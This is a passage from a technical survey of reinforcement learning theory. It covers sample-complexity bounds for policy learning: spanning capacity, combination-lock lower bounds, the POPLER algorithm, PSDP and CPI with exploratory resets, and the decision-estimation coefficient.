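If the transitions are deterministic and only the rewards are random, a learner with online access can match these bounds without a simulator, because it can reach any pair in the tree by repeating the actions that lead there.

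### Infinite classes

For infinite classes, the Natarajan dimension $d$ replaces $\log|\Pi|$. It is the size of the largest set of states that the class shatters. The class shatters a set if there are two different actions for each state in the set such that, for every way of choosing one of the two at each state, some policy in the class makes those choices. With two actions, the Natarajan dimension equals the VC dimension.

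A policy's score on a tree depends only on its actions in the states that the class can reach there, of which there are at most $H\,\mathfrak C(\Pi)$. On $m$ trees, the class can therefore produce at most

$$\Big(\frac{e\,m\,H\,\mathfrak C(\Pi)\,(A+1)^2}{2d}\Big)^d$$

different patterns of scores. The corresponding count for full trees contains $2^H$ in place of $H\,\mathfrak C(\Pi)$. Uniform convergence over trees follows as in the finite case. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ trees and $H\,\mathfrak C(\Pi)$ times as many calls.

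At fixed confidence, the lower bound is of order $(\mathfrak C(\Pi)+d/H)/\varepsilon^2$. The $d/H$ term comes from supervised learning. Some step contains at least $d/H$ of the states in the largest shattered set, and an environment can send the learner to a random one of these states and reward one action there. Jia and colleagues do not know whether the sum can be replaced by a product, as in the upper bound.

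### Easier environments and expert advice

The capacity describes the worst environment, and a real one may be much easier. Learners with a value-function class can benefit from this, since GOLF's sample size depends on the coverability of the actual environment. Li proves that a learner with only a policy class cannot always do the same, even with a generative model. In some problems with constant coverability, every algorithm needs a number of samples that grows with the spanning capacity, which is exponential in the horizon in this construction. Jia and colleagues had conjectured this in an earlier paper. Li sees the result as a formal version of the common belief that policy-learning methods cannot explore.

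Advice from an expert can remove the dependence on capacity. Suppose that the learner can ask for the value of any action in a state it visits, assuming that an expert takes over afterwards. If the expert's policy belongs to the class, an algorithm called AggreVaTe matches the expert to within $\varepsilon$ after on the order of

$$\frac{A^2H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

episodes and as many questions.

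If the expert's policy is outside the class, the advice can be useless. Jia and colleagues sketch an example with a binary tree. In one hidden state at the second-to-last step, one of the two actions earns a reward of 1. All the other states at that step lead to a random final state, where one of the two actions also earns 1, but the right action varies between final states without any pattern. The expert knows the right actions and can earn 1 by either route, so it gives every early action a value of 1. The learner can't memorize the right actions for all $2^H$ final states, so it has to find the hidden state without help. This takes a number of samples proportional to the spanning capacity, although one policy in the class earns as much as the expert.

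### Many locks, each seen once

The lower bound above also applies to online access. Jia and colleagues prove that no upper bound for online access is also polynomial in the spanning capacity.

Their environments build on the combination lock, the construction with good and bad states used to prove the no-free-lunch bound. There are $2^{2H}$ locks, and each episode starts in a random one. With $H = 60$ steps there are about $10^{36}$ locks, so a learner that runs a billion episodes has almost no chance of entering the same lock twice. With a simulator, it could return to the same lock any number of times.

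Each lock has two states at every step, and a hidden random labelling makes one of them good and the other bad. Each policy in the class is active in a fraction of about $\varepsilon$ of the locks, where it follows its own sequence of actions. In all the other locks it always takes action 0. One policy $\pi^\star$, unknown to the learner, determines how the environment behaves:

- In the locks where $\pi^\star$ is active, its actions lead from good state to good state. Any other action leads to a bad state, and the rest of the episode stays bad. The final reward is 1 with probability $\tfrac34$ if every action was right, and with probability $\tfrac12$ otherwise.
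- In all other locks the next state is random whatever the learner does, and the final reward is 1 with probability $\tfrac12$.

The value of $\pi^\star$ is therefore at least $\tfrac12+\varepsilon/8$, while every other policy in the class has a value of $\tfrac12$.

In an ordinary combination lock, a learner that sees the fall into a bad state can rule out every policy that would have taken the same action. Here the labels are random and the learner sees each lock only once, so the sequence of states looks like coin tosses whether or not the learner follows $\pi^\star$. Only the final reward is informative. On any one lock, each active policy follows a different sequence, so an episode can test at most one of them. Each candidate needs a few successful tests to tell a chance of $\tfrac34$ from a chance of $\tfrac12$, so the number of episodes must grow in proportion to the number of policies.

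The learner could also return a policy outside the class that copies different candidates in different locks. To be good enough, this policy has to copy $\pi^\star$ in at least an $\varepsilon/4$ fraction of the locks, and no single policy can do this for more than $4/\varepsilon$ candidates.

### Why the capacity of this class is small

A deterministic environment may connect the states of different locks in any order, so the class could still have a large capacity. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues make each policy active in each lock at random, with probability $\varepsilon$. The class contains $1/(6\varepsilon^\ell)$ policies, where the whole number $\ell$ sets the difficulty, so the expected number of policies active in all of $\ell$ given locks is $1/6$. They prove, without an explicit construction, that some outcome of the random choice leaves at most about $2\ell H$ policies active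 in any $\ell$ locks at once.

In any deterministic environment, policies that take action 1 in at most $\ell$ different locks can branch only in limited ways, so they reach on the order of $H^{4\ell}$ pairs. Once a path has taken action 1 in $\ell$ different locks, at most about $2\ell H$ policies can still be on it, so it cannot split into many more paths. The capacity is therefore at most a constant times $H^{4\ell+2}$.

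The resulting theorem holds for every sufficiently large $H$, every $\varepsilon$ between $2^{-cH}$ and $1/(100H)$ for a constant $c$, and every $\ell$ between 2 and $H$ with $1/\varepsilon^\ell\le2^H$. There is a class with $1/(6\varepsilon^\ell)$ policies and a capacity of at most order $H^{4\ell+2}$ that is hard to learn. Any learner that comes within $\varepsilon/16$ of the best policy with probability at least $\tfrac78$ in all these environments needs, in at least one of them, an average of at least

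$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{120\,\varepsilon^\ell},\ 2^{H/3-3}\Big\}$$

episodes. With a generative model, the sample size for the same class grows only like $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from the logarithm. Online, the power of $1/\varepsilon$ can be as large as $\ell$, so no fixed power is enough for all classes.

With $\varepsilon=2^{-\sqrt H}$ and $\ell=\sqrt H$, the capacity is $2^{O(\sqrt H\log H)}$ and the learner needs $2^{\Omega(H)}$ episodes, which eventually exceeds every polynomial in the capacity, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The gap appears only at very long horizons. Leaving out constant factors, at $H=10{,}000$ the capacity bound is about $10^{1608}$, still larger than the number of episodes, $2^{H/3}\approx10^{1003}$. At $H=100{,}000$ the capacity bound is about $10^{6330}$ and the number of episodes about $10^{10034}$. The theorem rules out a general polynomial bound in these quantities,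 but it gives no evidence that ordinary classes with small capacity are hard to learn online.

Since online learning in deterministic environments does obey the capacity bound, the difficulty comes from combining random transitions with the inability to go back.

### The sunflower property

In the hard class, two policies can differ in an enormous number of states, so data from one say little about another. Singletons are easier because each policy differs from the all-zero policy in only one state. The sunflower property generalizes this. A policy class is a $(K,D)$-sunflower if it has

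- a core of at most $K$ policies, which need not belong to the class, and
- for each policy $\pi$ in the class, a set $\mathcal S_\pi$ of at most $D$ special states, such that any stretch of an episode that $\pi$ can produce is either one that some core policy could produce or passes through a special state after its first step.

The special states of a policy make it a "petal" on the core. For singletons, the core consists of the all-zero policy and, for each step $h$, the policy that takes action 1 in every state at step $h$ and action 0 at all other steps. Each singleton has one special state, the one where it takes action 1. A stretch that doesn't enter this state after its first step contains action 1 at most once, at the beginning, so one of the $H+1$ core policies could have produced it. This gives $K=H+1$ and $D=1$. With the same core, two-tons have $D=2$, and one-active and all-active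 policies have $D=H$.

The property allows smaller weights when reweighting episodes. With uniformly random actions, the weight on a matching episode is $A^H$. If the learner runs a random core policy instead, any stretch without special states matches at least one of the $K$ core policies, so the weight is at most $K$. This estimate misses only the episodes that pass through special states. The learner can ignore special states that a policy rarely visits and collect more data starting from those it visits often.

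### POPLER

The algorithm that uses this idea is POPLER, short for Policy Optimization by Learning $\varepsilon$-Reachable States. It needs the core and the special states in advance, and since both depend only on the policy class, the learner can find them by enumeration before it collects any data. POPLER then works as follows:

1. Run randomly chosen core policies from the start and store the episodes.
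2. For each policy $\pi$ in the class, use the stored data to build a small model whose only states are the start, the special states of $\pi$ and the end.
3. Use these models to estimate how often each policy reaches its unexplored special states. If some policy reaches one with an estimated probability above $\varepsilon/(6D)$, run that policy until it gets there, then switch to a random core policy for the rest of the episode. Repeat this many times and store the data for that state.
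4. Return to step 2 until no such state is left.
5. Compute the value of every policy from its small model, and return the policy with the highest value.

The model in step 2 is a Markov reward process, an MDP without actions. Its transition from $s$ to $s'$ has the probability that $\pi$ goes from $s$ to $s'$ without passing through another special state, and the link carries the reward collected on the way. The value of this process equals $V^\pi$, so the learner needs only these few transitions and not the whole environment. It estimates them for all policies from the same data by giving each matching stretch the weight

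$$\frac{K}{\text{number of core policies that could have produced the stretch}}\ \le\ K .$$

The spanning capacity limits the number of states that POPLER explores. There can be at least as many special states as policies, but each explored state is reached by some policy with probability at least $\varepsilon/(12D)$. The highest probability with which any policy reaches a state, summed over all states and steps, is at most $H\,\mathfrak C(\Pi)$, because coverability never exceeds the capacity. So POPLER explores at most $12HD\,\mathfrak C(\Pi)/\varepsilon$ states. For the singletons with 20 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is at most 50,400 of the 21 million states. A policy reaches each special state left out with probability at most $\varepsilon/(4D)$ and has at most $D$ such states, so they change its value by at most $\varepsilon/4$.

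With probability at least $1-\delta$, POPLER finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class after

$$\tilde O\Big(\Big(\frac1{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H\,D^6\,\mathfrak C(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^4}\Big)K^2\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}\Big)$$

episodes, where $\tilde O$ hides constants and further logarithms. For infinite classes, the sum of $D$ and the Natarajan dimension replaces $\log|\Pi|$.

This guarantee is loose. For singletons with 20 steps and an accuracy of 0.1, POPLER's formula gives 1.9 billion episodes, ignoring hidden factors and the logarithm. Calculated the same way, uniformly random actions need about 100 million episodes, and a method designed for singletons needs about 800,000. POPLER's formula gives fewer episodes than random actions starting at 26 steps, and about 4,000 times fewer at 40 steps. POPLER also has to go through all the policies one by one, which is impossible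 for a large neural network.

### The missing characterization

Neither condition is enough on its own. The hard class of locks has a small spanning capacity but no sunflower structure with small $K$ and $D$. The opposite happens in the tree with one rewarded leaf and one policy for each path, where each policy takes its path's actions in the states on that path and action 0 everywhere else. This class has a core of 21 policies and at most 20 special states for each policy, but its capacity is $2^{20}$, and the learner still has to search the leaves one by one.

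A small spanning capacity is necessary for learning in every environment, but nobody has shown that the sunflower property is also necessary. Jia and colleagues ask whether a single necessary and sufficient condition could replace both, as finite VC dimension does in classification. In 2025, Li still listed the sample complexity of online learning as an open problem.

*Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a different kind of sufficient condition, for algorithms that improve a policy in small steps. The condition, variational gradient dominance, means roughly that a small move within the class can noticeably improve any policy that is far from the best in the class. It allows efficient learning without realizability, and practitioners can partly measure it, but it depends on the environment as well as the policy class.

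## Policy learning when training can start from chosen states

POPLER spends most of its episodes finding states that its policies can reach, so that it can collect data from them. If the learner received such starting states in advance, it would not have to explore. Theorists have asked whether policy learning would then be efficient without a small spanning capacity or strong assumptions about the policy class.

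Li's result on coverability showed that it is not enough for good starting states to exist. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) constructs combination locks with one good and one bad hidden state per step, so the coverability is only 2. Each step has $2^{2H}$ possible observations, but only $2^H$ of them belong to the good state. With 20 steps, a learner that picks an observation at random and queries a generative model hits a good one about once in a million tries. The generative model therefore hardly helps, and the learner needs direct access to good starting states to benefit from them.

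### Exploratory resets

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner start from states drawn from a restart distribution. The episodic version uses the exploratory resets described at the start, with one distribution $\mu_h$ over states for each step $h$. As with offline data, the concentrability $C_{\text{conc}}$ measures how well these distributions cover what the policies visit, but here it compares states instead of state-action pairs and considers only policies in the class.

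In the two-room game, resetting to each room with probability 1/2 gives a concentrability of 2, because "left" always leads to room A. This reset lets the learner practise opening the box in room B before it has learned to go right.

### Policy Search by Dynamic Programming

Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), which Bagnell, Kakade, Ng and Schneider published in 2003, learns the last step first:

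1. Start many episodes from $\mu_H$, take a random action in each, and record the reward. For step $H$, choose the rule in the class that would have earned the most on these records.
2. Go back one step. Start episodes from that step's reset distribution, take one random action, and then follow the rules already chosen for the later steps. Again choose the rule that would have earned the most, counting only the episodes in which it agrees with the random action.
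3. Repeat until the first step, and return the chosen rules as one policy.

Reweighting a single random action, as in OLIVE, increases the sample complexity by only a factor of $A$. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a web page on the history of such methods, classifies PSDP as a reduction of reinforcement learning to binary classification.

The guarantee has two sources of error. One is the statistical error $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ of each choice, which is of order $\sqrt{A\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n}$ for $n$ episodes per step. The other arises when no rule in the class takes the best action in every state. Let $Q^{\hat\pi}(x,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $x$ and then following the rules already chosen. Then

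$$V^\star-V^{\hat\pi}\le C_{\text{conc}}\sum_{h=1}^H\big(\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}+\varepsilon_h\big),\qquad \varepsilon_h=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim\mu_h}\Big[\max_a Q^{\hat\pi}(x,a)-Q^{\hat\pi}(x,\pi(x))\Big].$$

Policy completeness makes every $\varepsilon_h$ zero. It requires that for every policy $\pi$ in the class and every step, the class contains a policy that takes the action with the largest $Q^\pi$ in every state at that step. Realizability requires this only when $\pi$ is optimal. Like Bellman completeness, policy completeness depends on both the class and the environment.

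The proof needs completeness when it switches from the states that the optimal policy visits to the states in $\mu_h$. The switch increases the average shortfall by a factor of at most $C_{\text{conc}}$, but this bound requires a shortfall that is never negative. Shortfall from the best action meets that condition, but shortfall from the best rule in the class may not, because that rule can do worse than PSDP's choice in some states. The proof therefore has to compare PSDP's choice with the best action in every state, and completeness guarantees that the class contains a rule that always takes that action.

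For a complete class of $2^{1000}$ policies, with two actions and a concentrability of 4, when the horizon is at least 18 steps, PSDP's guarantee requires fewer episodes than uniformly random actions do. At 40 steps, it requires about half a million times fewer.

### Conservative Policy Iteration

Kakade and Langford's own algorithm, Conservative Policy Iteration (CPI), keeps a complete policy and improves it gradually:

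1. Run the current policy from the reset distribution and estimate how much each action would gain or lose in the states it visits.
2. Find the policy in the class with the largest average gain.
3. If that gain is below a threshold, stop and return the current policy.
4. Otherwise, mix a small share of the new policy into the current one and go back to the first step.

The share has to be small because the estimated gains apply to the states the current policy visits, and a large change to the policy would lead to different states.

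Conservative policy iteration (CPI) needs completeness to guarantee that the policy it stops at is nearly optimal. It stops when no policy in the class offers a noticeable average gain over the current one, which implies near-optimality only if the class contains an improvement whenever one exists. Since CPI's current policy is a mixture, this condition must hold for mixtures too.

Without completeness or coverage, CPI still reaches a local optimum, though this may be far from the best policy. Agarwal, Bullins and Singh (2022) give a sample complexity of order $\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^4$ for reaching one, and reduce it to $\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^3$ with a variance-reduced version of CPI. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, this reduces the bound by a factor of ten, ignoring constants.

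### How both algorithms fail without completeness

Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that PSDP can fail on a two-step problem, even if the class contains the optimal policy. In the following variant of their example, the class has four policies, each fixing one action per step. The first step has two states, the start state and a side state that no policy can reach.

| First-step state | Action 0 leads to | Action 1 leads to |
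|---|---|---|
| Start | a room worth 0 | a room where action 0 earns 0.5 and action 1 earns $0.5+\gamma$ |
| Side state | a room worth 0.9 | a room where action 0 earns 0 and action 1 earns 1 |

Action 1 is optimal in every state. The reset distribution is uniform over the two first-step states and, at the second step, over the two rooms that can follow the start, so the concentrability is 2. For any sample size, if $\gamma$ is small enough, PSDP's estimates can't separate the two actions at the second step, and it picks action 0 about half of the time. When it does, action 0 at the first step averages 0.45 over the resets and action 1 averages 0.25, so PSDP picks action 0 there too. The resulting policy earns nothing from the start, although another policy in the class earns more than 0.5. CPI stops immediately if it begins with action 0 at both steps.

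The class is realizable but not complete. If the second action is 0, the best first action is 1 at the start and 0 in the side state, and no policy in the class does both. A learner that ran all four policies from the start would easily find the best one, so the example shows a weakness in the two algorithms rather than a hard problem.

PSDP does better if the reset distribution is a mixture of the state distributions of policies in the class, because then it contains no unreachable states. But with realizability alone, a mistake at one step distorts the comparison at the step before, and errors can multiply back to the start. The number of samples needed is then at most of order $C_{\text{conc}}^{O(H)}$. For ten steps and a concentrability of 4, the statistical error grows by a factor of at most 40 with completeness, while the bound without completeness allows a factor of about 100 million.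 Krishnamurthy and colleagues also construct environments in which PSDP's error grows exponentially with the horizon, assuming that each round may return any rule within $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ of the best. These environments have so few states that a table-based learner could solve them.

### Resets that reveal nothing

These failures concern two particular algorithms. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a much broader limit for agnostic learning. For every horizon $H$, they construct a class of $2^H$ policies, a family of environments with two actions, and a reset distribution with concentrability at most 6. Any deterministic algorithm that is proper, meaning that it returns a policy from the class, needs $2^{\Omega(H)}$ episodes in at least one of these environments to return a policy within $1/16$ of the best.

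The restriction to deterministic algorithms matters little, because the proof draws the environment at random and a randomized algorithm is a mixture of deterministic ones. The restriction to proper algorithms matters more, because the theorem does not formally rule out a learner that returns a policy outside the class.

The construction is a combination lock with three hidden states per step: good, bad and distractor. The right action keeps the learner in a good or a distractor state, and a wrong one sends it to a bad state for the rest of the episode. Episodes from the usual start begin in a good state and can never reach a distractor state. Each hidden state produces its own very large set of observations, so the learner almost never sees the same observation twice and cannot tell which hidden state it is in.

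At the last step, the right action gives a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the distractor, and the wrong action gives the reverse. A bad state gives a reward of 1 with probability one half. A reset lands in a good state a quarter of the time, in a distractor a quarter of the time, and in a bad state half the time. The table shows the expected reward from a reset for each kind of action sequence.

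| Hidden state at the reset | Probability | All actions right | Only the last action wrong | An earlier action wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Distractor | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Bad | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

After a reset, every action sequence earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, so these rewards give no information about the right actions. The learner has to search from the usual start, where rewards differ from a fair coin toss only if the first $H-1$ actions are all right. With $H = 40$, it must find one sequence among about 550 billion.

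### Returning to the same state

The distractors would not mislead a learner that could also return to states it has already visited. It could go back to an observation from the last step, try both actions repeatedly, and work out from the rewards which hidden state it was in. It could then do the same for the previous step.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the combination of exploratory and local resets "hybrid resets" and use them in an algorithm, PLHR. It builds a small MDP, the policy emulator, from observations sampled from the resets. To decide which sampled observations a new one resembles, PLHR runs test policies from each of them and compares the rewards. The emulator must give the value of every policy in the class to within $\varepsilon$, which is uniform convergence again, but it need not resemble the environment in detail. PLHR then returns the policy that does best in the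 emulator.

PLHR works without realizability, and its sample size is polynomial in the horizon, the number of hidden states and $\log|\Pi|$. But it applies only to environments with a few hidden states that the observations reveal, like the rooms with camera images. It also requires pushforward concentrability, Xie and Jiang's condition that the data cover every possible successor of every state, even of states that no policy reaches:

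$$C_{\text{push}}=\max_{h,\,x,\,a,\,x'}\frac{P(x'\mid x,a)}{\mu_{h+1}(x')} .$$

In the two-step example, $C_{\text{push}}$ is infinite because no reset starts in the rooms behind the side state. Small policy emulators exist in every environment where some reset distribution has a small $C_{\text{push}}$, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues do not know how to build them efficiently in general. The obvious method needs more samples as the spanning capacity grows.

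### What realizability buys

The distractor construction depends on a policy class that does not contain the optimal policy, because the best last action differs between good and distractor states. So it left open whether realizability and exploratory resets are enough together. Gene Li's survey post *An Incomplete Theory for RL* listed this as an open problem, and Li suspected that the answer was no.

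*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, August 2026) confirmed this with theorems obtained using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. The paper distinguishes $C_{\text{push}}$ from all-policy concentrability $C_{\text{all}}$, which counts all policies instead of only those in the class. In general, $C_{\text{conc}}\le C_{\text{all}}\le C_{\text{push}}$. The table shows how the number of episodes depends on the horizon when the coverage coefficient and the number of actions are constant.

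| Assumption about the policy class | Small $C_{\text{all}}$ | Small $C_{\text{push}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy completeness | polynomial | polynomial |
| Realizability | exponential in $H$ | exponential in $\sqrt H$ |
| None | exponential in $H$ | exponential in $H$ |

Realizability and a bound on either coefficient are not enough to guarantee a polynomial sample size. When only $C_{\text{all}}$ is small, realizability doesn't help at all in the worst case. Li constructs a realizable class of $2^H$ policies with $C_{\text{all}}\le4$ for which any proper deterministic algorithm needs $2^{\Omega(H)}$ episodes to come within $1/8$ of the best policy's value.

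This lock has four hidden states per step, and its final rewards are 1/2 in the good state, 0 in the bad state, 1 in the "verifier" and 1/2 in the "neutral" state. Episodes from the usual start begin in the good state. During the first half of the episode, a wrong action turns good into bad and verifier into neutral. During the second half, good and neutral are safe, but a wrong action turns verifier into bad. Resets in the first half pick each hidden state a quarter of the time, with these results:

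| Hidden state at the reset | All remaining actions right | A mistake in the first half | A mistake only in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verifier | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Any sequence with a mistake earns 1/2 or 0 equally often, wherever the mistake is, and so does any sequence that starts from a reset in the second half. The learner gets information only if it guesses all the remaining actions correctly, and there are at least about $H/2$ of them, so it can't start near the middle and work backwards one action at a time. From the usual start, it has to guess the first $H/2$ actions correctly before it earns anything. The right actions are optimal in every hidden state, so the class is realizable.

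The construction relies on resets that cover the verifier in the first half but not in the second. A small $C_{\text{all}}$ allows such resets because no policy reaches the verifier from the usual start, but a small $C_{\text{push}}$ rules them out.

### Learning in blocks

With small $C_{\text{push}}$, realizability does help. Li's algorithm BlockPSDP divides the horizon into $\sqrt H$ blocks of $\sqrt H$ steps and works backwards, one block at a time. Within a block it takes random actions and reweights the episodes, and after the block it follows the policy it has already learned. If $e_k$ is the average shortfall from the optimal policy over the resets at the start of block $k$, and $\eta$ is the statistical error within a block, then

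$$e_k\le\eta+C_{\text{push}}\,e_{k+1}.$$

With 100 steps, the error can grow at only nine block boundaries, compared with 99 step boundaries for ordinary PSDP. In exchange, the reweighting factor rises from 2 to $2^{10}=1024$ for two actions. The total number of episodes is at most of order

$$\frac{(A\,C_{\text{push}})^{2\sqrt H}\,H^{3/2}}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{H|\Pi|}{\delta}.$$

For two actions, $C_{\text{push}}=4$ and 100 steps, the exponential factor is $2^{60}$, compared with $2^{100}$ for taking random actions at every step. Even the smaller factor requires far too many episodes to run.

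Li also proves that a sample complexity exponential in $\sqrt H$ is unavoidable. The lower bound uses a secret key of $\sqrt H$ actions that repeats in every block, and decoy states that hide the reward signal of each block behind the next. The learner has to guess the whole key or detect a signal that shrinks fourfold with every block. The bound is restrictive only at long horizons. With 100 steps there are only 1,024 keys, which a learner could try one by one, while with 400 steps there are about a million.

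### Consequences for practice

Policy search can still be inefficient even when the policy class is small and the starting states cover everything it can reach. Training with PSDP or CPI also requires reason to believe that the class contains an improvement whenever one exists, which is hard to check in advance. If the simulator can save and restore states, doing so may help more than improving the reset distribution.

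The choice of resets still matters. All three lower-bound constructions with resets put weight on hidden states that no policy reaches from the usual start, so they do not apply to a learner that collects its starting states by running policies from its own class. For such a learner, PSDP's guarantee without completeness is still exponential in the horizon, but neither paper proves that this dependence is unavoidable.

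## The decision-estimation coefficient and whether one measure can suffice

A small eluder dimension, Bellman rank or coverability guarantees that some algorithm succeeds, but none of the three is necessary. Suppose that one of $2^{20}$ slot machines pays 1 on average and the others pay 0. Another 20 machines encode the winner's number in binary, one digit each, and pay 1/2 on average if the digit is 1 and 0 if it is 0. Every payout includes noise with variance 1. The eluder dimension is about a million, because the winner could always be a machine that the learner has not tried. But a learner can identify the winner with 95 percent confidence by playing each of the 20 additional machines 127 times, for a total of 2,540 plays.

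In classification, a finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient for learnability. A similar measure for interactive learning has to account for what each decision reveals. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) proposed the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) for this purpose.

### Regret against information

The DEC applies to any problem in which a learner makes decisions in rounds. In each round the learner picks a decision $\pi$, and the environment draws a reward and an observation from a distribution $M^\star(\pi)$. In a bandit problem the decision is which arm to pull. In reinforcement learning the decision is a whole policy, the reward is the total over the episode, and the observation is the trajectory. The learner knows a class $\mathcal M$ of models that contains the true model $M^\star$. For a model $M$, $f^M(\pi)$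 denotes the expected reward of $\pi$, and $\pi_M$ denotes the best decision.

For a reference model $\overline M$, which stands for the learner's current guess, the DEC is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M,\overline M)=\min_{p}\ \max_{M\in\mathcal M}\ \mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\Big[f^M(\pi_M)-f^M(\pi)-\gamma\,D^2_H\big(M(\pi),\overline M(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

- The difference $f^M(\pi_M)-f^M(\pi)$ is the regret, the reward that the learner loses by choosing $\pi$ if $M$ is the true model.
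- The squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_x(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)})^2$ measures information. It lies between 0 and 2, and it is large if the outcome of $\pi$ would look very different under $M$ and under the guess. For a fair coin and one that lands heads 60 percent of the time, it is about 0.01, and telling them apart takes on the order of $1/0.01=100$ tosses.
- The number $\gamma$ is the exchange rate, the amount of regret that the learner accepts for one unit of information.
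- The learner chooses a distribution $p$ over decisions, and then an adversary chooses the model that is worst for it.

If the DEC is small, the learner can act so that, whichever model is true, it either loses little or finds out that its guess is wrong. We write $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M)$ for the largest DEC over reference models, which include mixtures of models in the class because a learner's guess is often a weighted average of them.

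The Hellinger distance compares whole distributions, and comparing only average rewards would not be enough. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the best arm has a slightly higher average reward than the others and also encodes its own number in far-off decimal places of its rewards. If its advantage is 0.01, the squared difference in average rewards is 0.0001, which suggests that about 10,000 plays per arm are needed. But one play of each arm is enough to identify the best one, and the Hellinger distance for that arm is correspondingly large.

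Observations matter in the same way in reinforcement learning. A learner that saw only the total reward of each episode would need exponentially many episodes, even in environments with few states. When the learner observes the trajectory, Foster and colleagues bound the DEC for $S$ states, $A$ actions and horizon $H$ by $26H^2SA/\gamma$.

### From estimation to decisions

The definition leads directly to an algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D). In each round $t$ it does the following:

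1. Use the data so far to compute an estimate $\hat M_t$ of the true model.
2. Find the distribution $p_t$ that attains the minimum in the DEC, with $\hat M_t$ as the reference model.
3. Draw a decision from $p_t$, carry it out, and add the outcome to the data.

The regret bound takes a few lines. Add and subtract $\gamma$ times the squared Hellinger distance between $M^\star$ and $\hat M_t$ in each round. The regret minus this quantity is at most $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M,\hat M_t)$, because $M^\star$ is one of the models over which the definition takes the maximum. Summing over $T$ rounds gives

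$$\text{total regret}\ \le\ T\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M)+\gamma\,\mathrm{Est},$$

where $\mathrm{Est}$ is the total estimation error in squared Hellinger distance over the decisions made.

Estimating the model is an online prediction problem with full feedback, like the online regression step in contextual bandits, so it does not matter that earlier decisions influence later data. For a finite class, Vovk's aggregating algorithm keeps the expected value of $\mathrm{Est}$ below $\log|\mathcal M|$. It predicts with an average of all the models, weighted by the probability that each assigned to the data so far.

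If the DEC is at most $d/\gamma$, the best choice of $\gamma$ gives a total regret of at most $2\sqrt{d\,T\log|\mathcal M|}$. With $d=10$, $2^{20}$ models and 100,000 rounds, this bound is about 7,400, or 0.074 per round. The expected shortfall of a past decision picked at random is then also at most about 0.074, so a bound on regret gives a bound on sample complexity.

### The K-armed bandit

For $K$ arms with rewards between 0 and 1, where observing one arm's reward gives no information about the others, the DEC is about $K/\gamma$.

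For the lower bound, let every arm pay 1 with probability 1/2 in the reference model. In the alternative $M_i$, arm $i$ pays with probability $1/2+\Delta$. If the adversary picks $i$ at random, any decision misses the better arm with probability at least 1/2, so the expected regret is at least $\Delta/2$. Only a play of arm $i$ gives information, at most $3\Delta^2$, and it happens with probability $1/K$. The DEC is therefore at least

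$$\frac\Delta2-\frac{3\gamma\Delta^2}{K},$$

which equals $K/(48\gamma)$ for $\Delta=K/(12\gamma)$.

For the upper bound, a simple rule called inverse gap weighting is enough. Let $g(\pi)$ be the gap between the highest estimated payout and the estimated payout of arm $\pi$. The rule plays each arm with probability

$$p(\pi)=\frac{1}{\lambda+2\gamma\,g(\pi)},$$

where $\lambda$, a number between 1 and $K$, makes the probabilities add up to 1. For three arms with estimated payouts of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 and $\gamma=50$, the probabilities are about 89, 9 and 2 percent.

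To see why this works, split the regret into three parts:

- The learner plays arms that look worse than the best. On average this costs at most $(K-1)/(2\gamma)$ in estimated payout, since each arm contributes at most $1/(2\gamma)$.
- The estimates for the arms it plays may be wrong. This costs at most $1/(2\gamma)$ plus $\gamma/2$ times the average squared error.
- The truly best arm may pay more than the highest estimate. If its estimate is far too low, the learner still plays it often enough to notice, and the cost is at most $K/(2\gamma)$ plus another $\gamma/2$ times the average squared error.

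The sum is $K/\gamma$ plus $\gamma$ times the average squared error. The squared error of the mean payout never exceeds the squared Hellinger distance, so the DEC is at most $K/\gamma$.

At the other extreme, a learner that sees the payouts of all arms after every play has a DEC of order $1/\gamma$, whatever the number of arms. It can play the arm that looks best, because every decision gives the same information.

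Inverse gap weighting also extends to environments with few states. For every step, state and action, the learner finds a policy that reaches that combination often in the estimated model without giving up much estimated reward. It then assigns each of these policies a probability that shrinks as the policy's estimated reward falls further below the best policy's. With 20 steps, 100 states and two actions, it considers about 4,000 policies, out of 2^2000 deterministic ones. For general model classes, nobody knows an efficient way to solve the min-max problem in step 2 of E2D.

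### A lower bound for every model class

Foster and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than the DEC allows. Leaving out constants and logarithms, for every model class and every algorithm there is a model in the class with

$$\text{total regret}\ \gtrsim\ \max_\gamma\ \min\big\{T\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M),\ \gamma\big\}.$$

The exact statement uses a localized DEC, in which the adversary may choose only models whose best reward exceeds the reference model's by at most a small amount. For $K$ arms, setting $\gamma=\sqrt{KT}$ makes both terms equal to $\sqrt{KT}$, the known optimal rate.

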